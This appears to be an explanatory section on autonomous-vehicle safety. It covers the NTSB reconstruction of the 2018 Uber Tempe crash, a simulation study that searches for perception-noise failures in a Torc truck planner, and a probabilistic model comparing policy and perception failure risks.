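Public investigators can obtain data that companies otherwise keep private. On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a modular system with hand-designed rules for predicting paths and responding to hazards, rather than a reinforcement learning agent.

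The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions. It treated an object in the class "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
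| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. The software then detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second. Uber feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme maneuvers, and it relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been looking down toward her phone. After that second, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman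 at 39 mph (about 17 m/s).

Those limits can be used to estimate when it became too late for the software to stop the car. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so stopping from the car's speed of 20 m/s would have taken about 42 m. The car was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the crash, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m remained. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 m if the brakes had reached full force instantly.

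The perception system tracked the woman until the crash, but it kept changing how it classified her. This was dangerous because the software discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never used her movement across the road to predict her path. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

A reinforcement learning agent given the same predictions would have had little reason to brake at 2.5 seconds, even with exact Q-values. An agent given her last few positions might have detected that she was crossing.

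The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor oversight of operators. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which would have served as another runtime check. After the crash, Uber made both available again. It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes, and to allow full braking within the limits even when a collision is unavoidable.

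### A search for dangerous noise in a commercial truck system

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with Torc Robotics to search for failures in the driving software of its automated truck, rather than investigating them after they happened. The truck's planner generates possible paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules and then refines it, so this driver is not a reinforcement learning agent either.

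In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while perception misreports that vehicle's position. The error at each step comes from a bell curve centered on zero, and it grows with distance. At 50 m, its standard deviation along the road is 2 m. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the errors:

- Random sampling draws them directly from the bell curve.
- Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose them. The agent controls the noise, not the truck. It earns more for likely errors and loses points if the run ends without a collision.
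- Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative network on the 30% of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, then repeats the process with new sequences.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 9 runs, or 3% |

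The planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs with ordinary noise, so its collision rate in this scenario is below about 0.15% at 95% confidence. A standard car-following model collided in 40.1% of random runs.

The 94.6% figure does not predict how often a truck would fail on the road, because the trained agent chose combinations of errors that would almost never occur by chance. Under the assumed noise model, these sequences of errors were hundreds of orders of magnitude less likely than those from the diffusion method. Warner and colleagues found that the diffusion method's errors were about as likely as random ones, so its nine collisions are more worrying.

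They classify four of the nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s², and the other five as planner failures. But the required braking passed that level only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so an earlier response might have prevented some of those four too.

Collisions occurred only when the other vehicle's reported position was biased to the left. The researchers reduced 300 collision sequences from the stress tests to three typical ones, and these caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. Independent random errors rarely produce such a bias, so the 2,000 random runs provide little evidence that the system is safe when errors persist.

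Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's real sensor noise. They treat their noise model as an upper limit and argue that a sensor within it should be at least as safe. This does not follow for a sensor with small but constant errors, because the model makes such errors extremely unlikely. They also tested only variants of one maneuver, with errors only in the nearest vehicle's position, and they leave open how well the results apply to real trucks. Torc funded the work, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper.

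The study shows that perception error alone can make a reliable commercial planner crash in simulation. Because the planner has no learned Q-values, the study cannot show how much approximation error would add to the risk of a crash.

### A model that compares policy and perception failures

Popov and colleagues, at City St George's, University of London, and Intel, compared the two kinds of failure in a mathematical model. A simulated car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is traveling faster than 15 m/s, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The rates of change between states come from recordings of human drivers. Accidents can happen only during hazards, and they count as serious only above 15 m/s.

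The table gives the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving, about a year nonstop. In each row, the other component works perfectly as long as perception notices the hazard immediately.

| What fails | How often | Probability of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 10⁻⁵ per hour of hazard | 1.2% |
| Policy | 10⁻⁶ per hour of hazard | About 0.1% |
| Perception | 10⁻³ per hazard | 0.1% |
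| Perception | 10⁻⁴ per hazard | About 0.01% |

Popov and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that even very small policy failure rates lead to far more accidents than perception failures do. A policy failure rate of 10⁻⁶ carries about the same risk as a perception failure probability of 10⁻³. They also describe the worst policy result as two orders of magnitude above the worst perception result, but for serious accidents the two results are 1.2% and 0.1%, a factor of about 12.

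The model also counts the two kinds of failure differently. A policy failure is by definition an accident, while a perception failure only delays detection of a hazard, by an average of 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections. The car always detects the hazard eventually, and in this comparison no accident can happen during the delay.

If a hazard lasts three seconds, a policy with an accident rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour causes an accident in about 1 of 120 million hazards. Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, but this leads to an accident only if the policy also fails after the late detection. In a related test, Popov and colleagues set the rate of such failures to at most 10⁻³ per hour, or about 1 in 1.2 million late detections. Overlooked hazards therefore lead to an accident in at most about 1 of 1.2 billion hazards, a tenth of the policy's figure, which is close to the difference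 in the table.

The result therefore holds only if late detection almost never causes an accident. If 1 in 1,000 late detections ended in an accident, perception failures would cause 1 accident per million hazards, about 120 times as many as the policy causes. In the running example, losing sight of the car ahead for two seconds made a collision inevitable.

In the model, the "policy" includes any runtime check, so its failure rates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ count only the dangerous decisions that the check did not stop. Popov and colleagues consider a rate of 10⁻⁶ very hard to demonstrate. They also call their perception failure probabilities "likely very optimistic", and higher values would raise perception's share of the accidents.

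The model is meant to help designers decide how reliable each component must be while a fleet has not yet driven enough to measure its accident rate. Manufacturers could replace the assumed rates with measured ones by recording how many hazards their cars detect on time or late, and how many of each end in an accident. But accidents are rare, so these estimates would remain uncertain for a long time.
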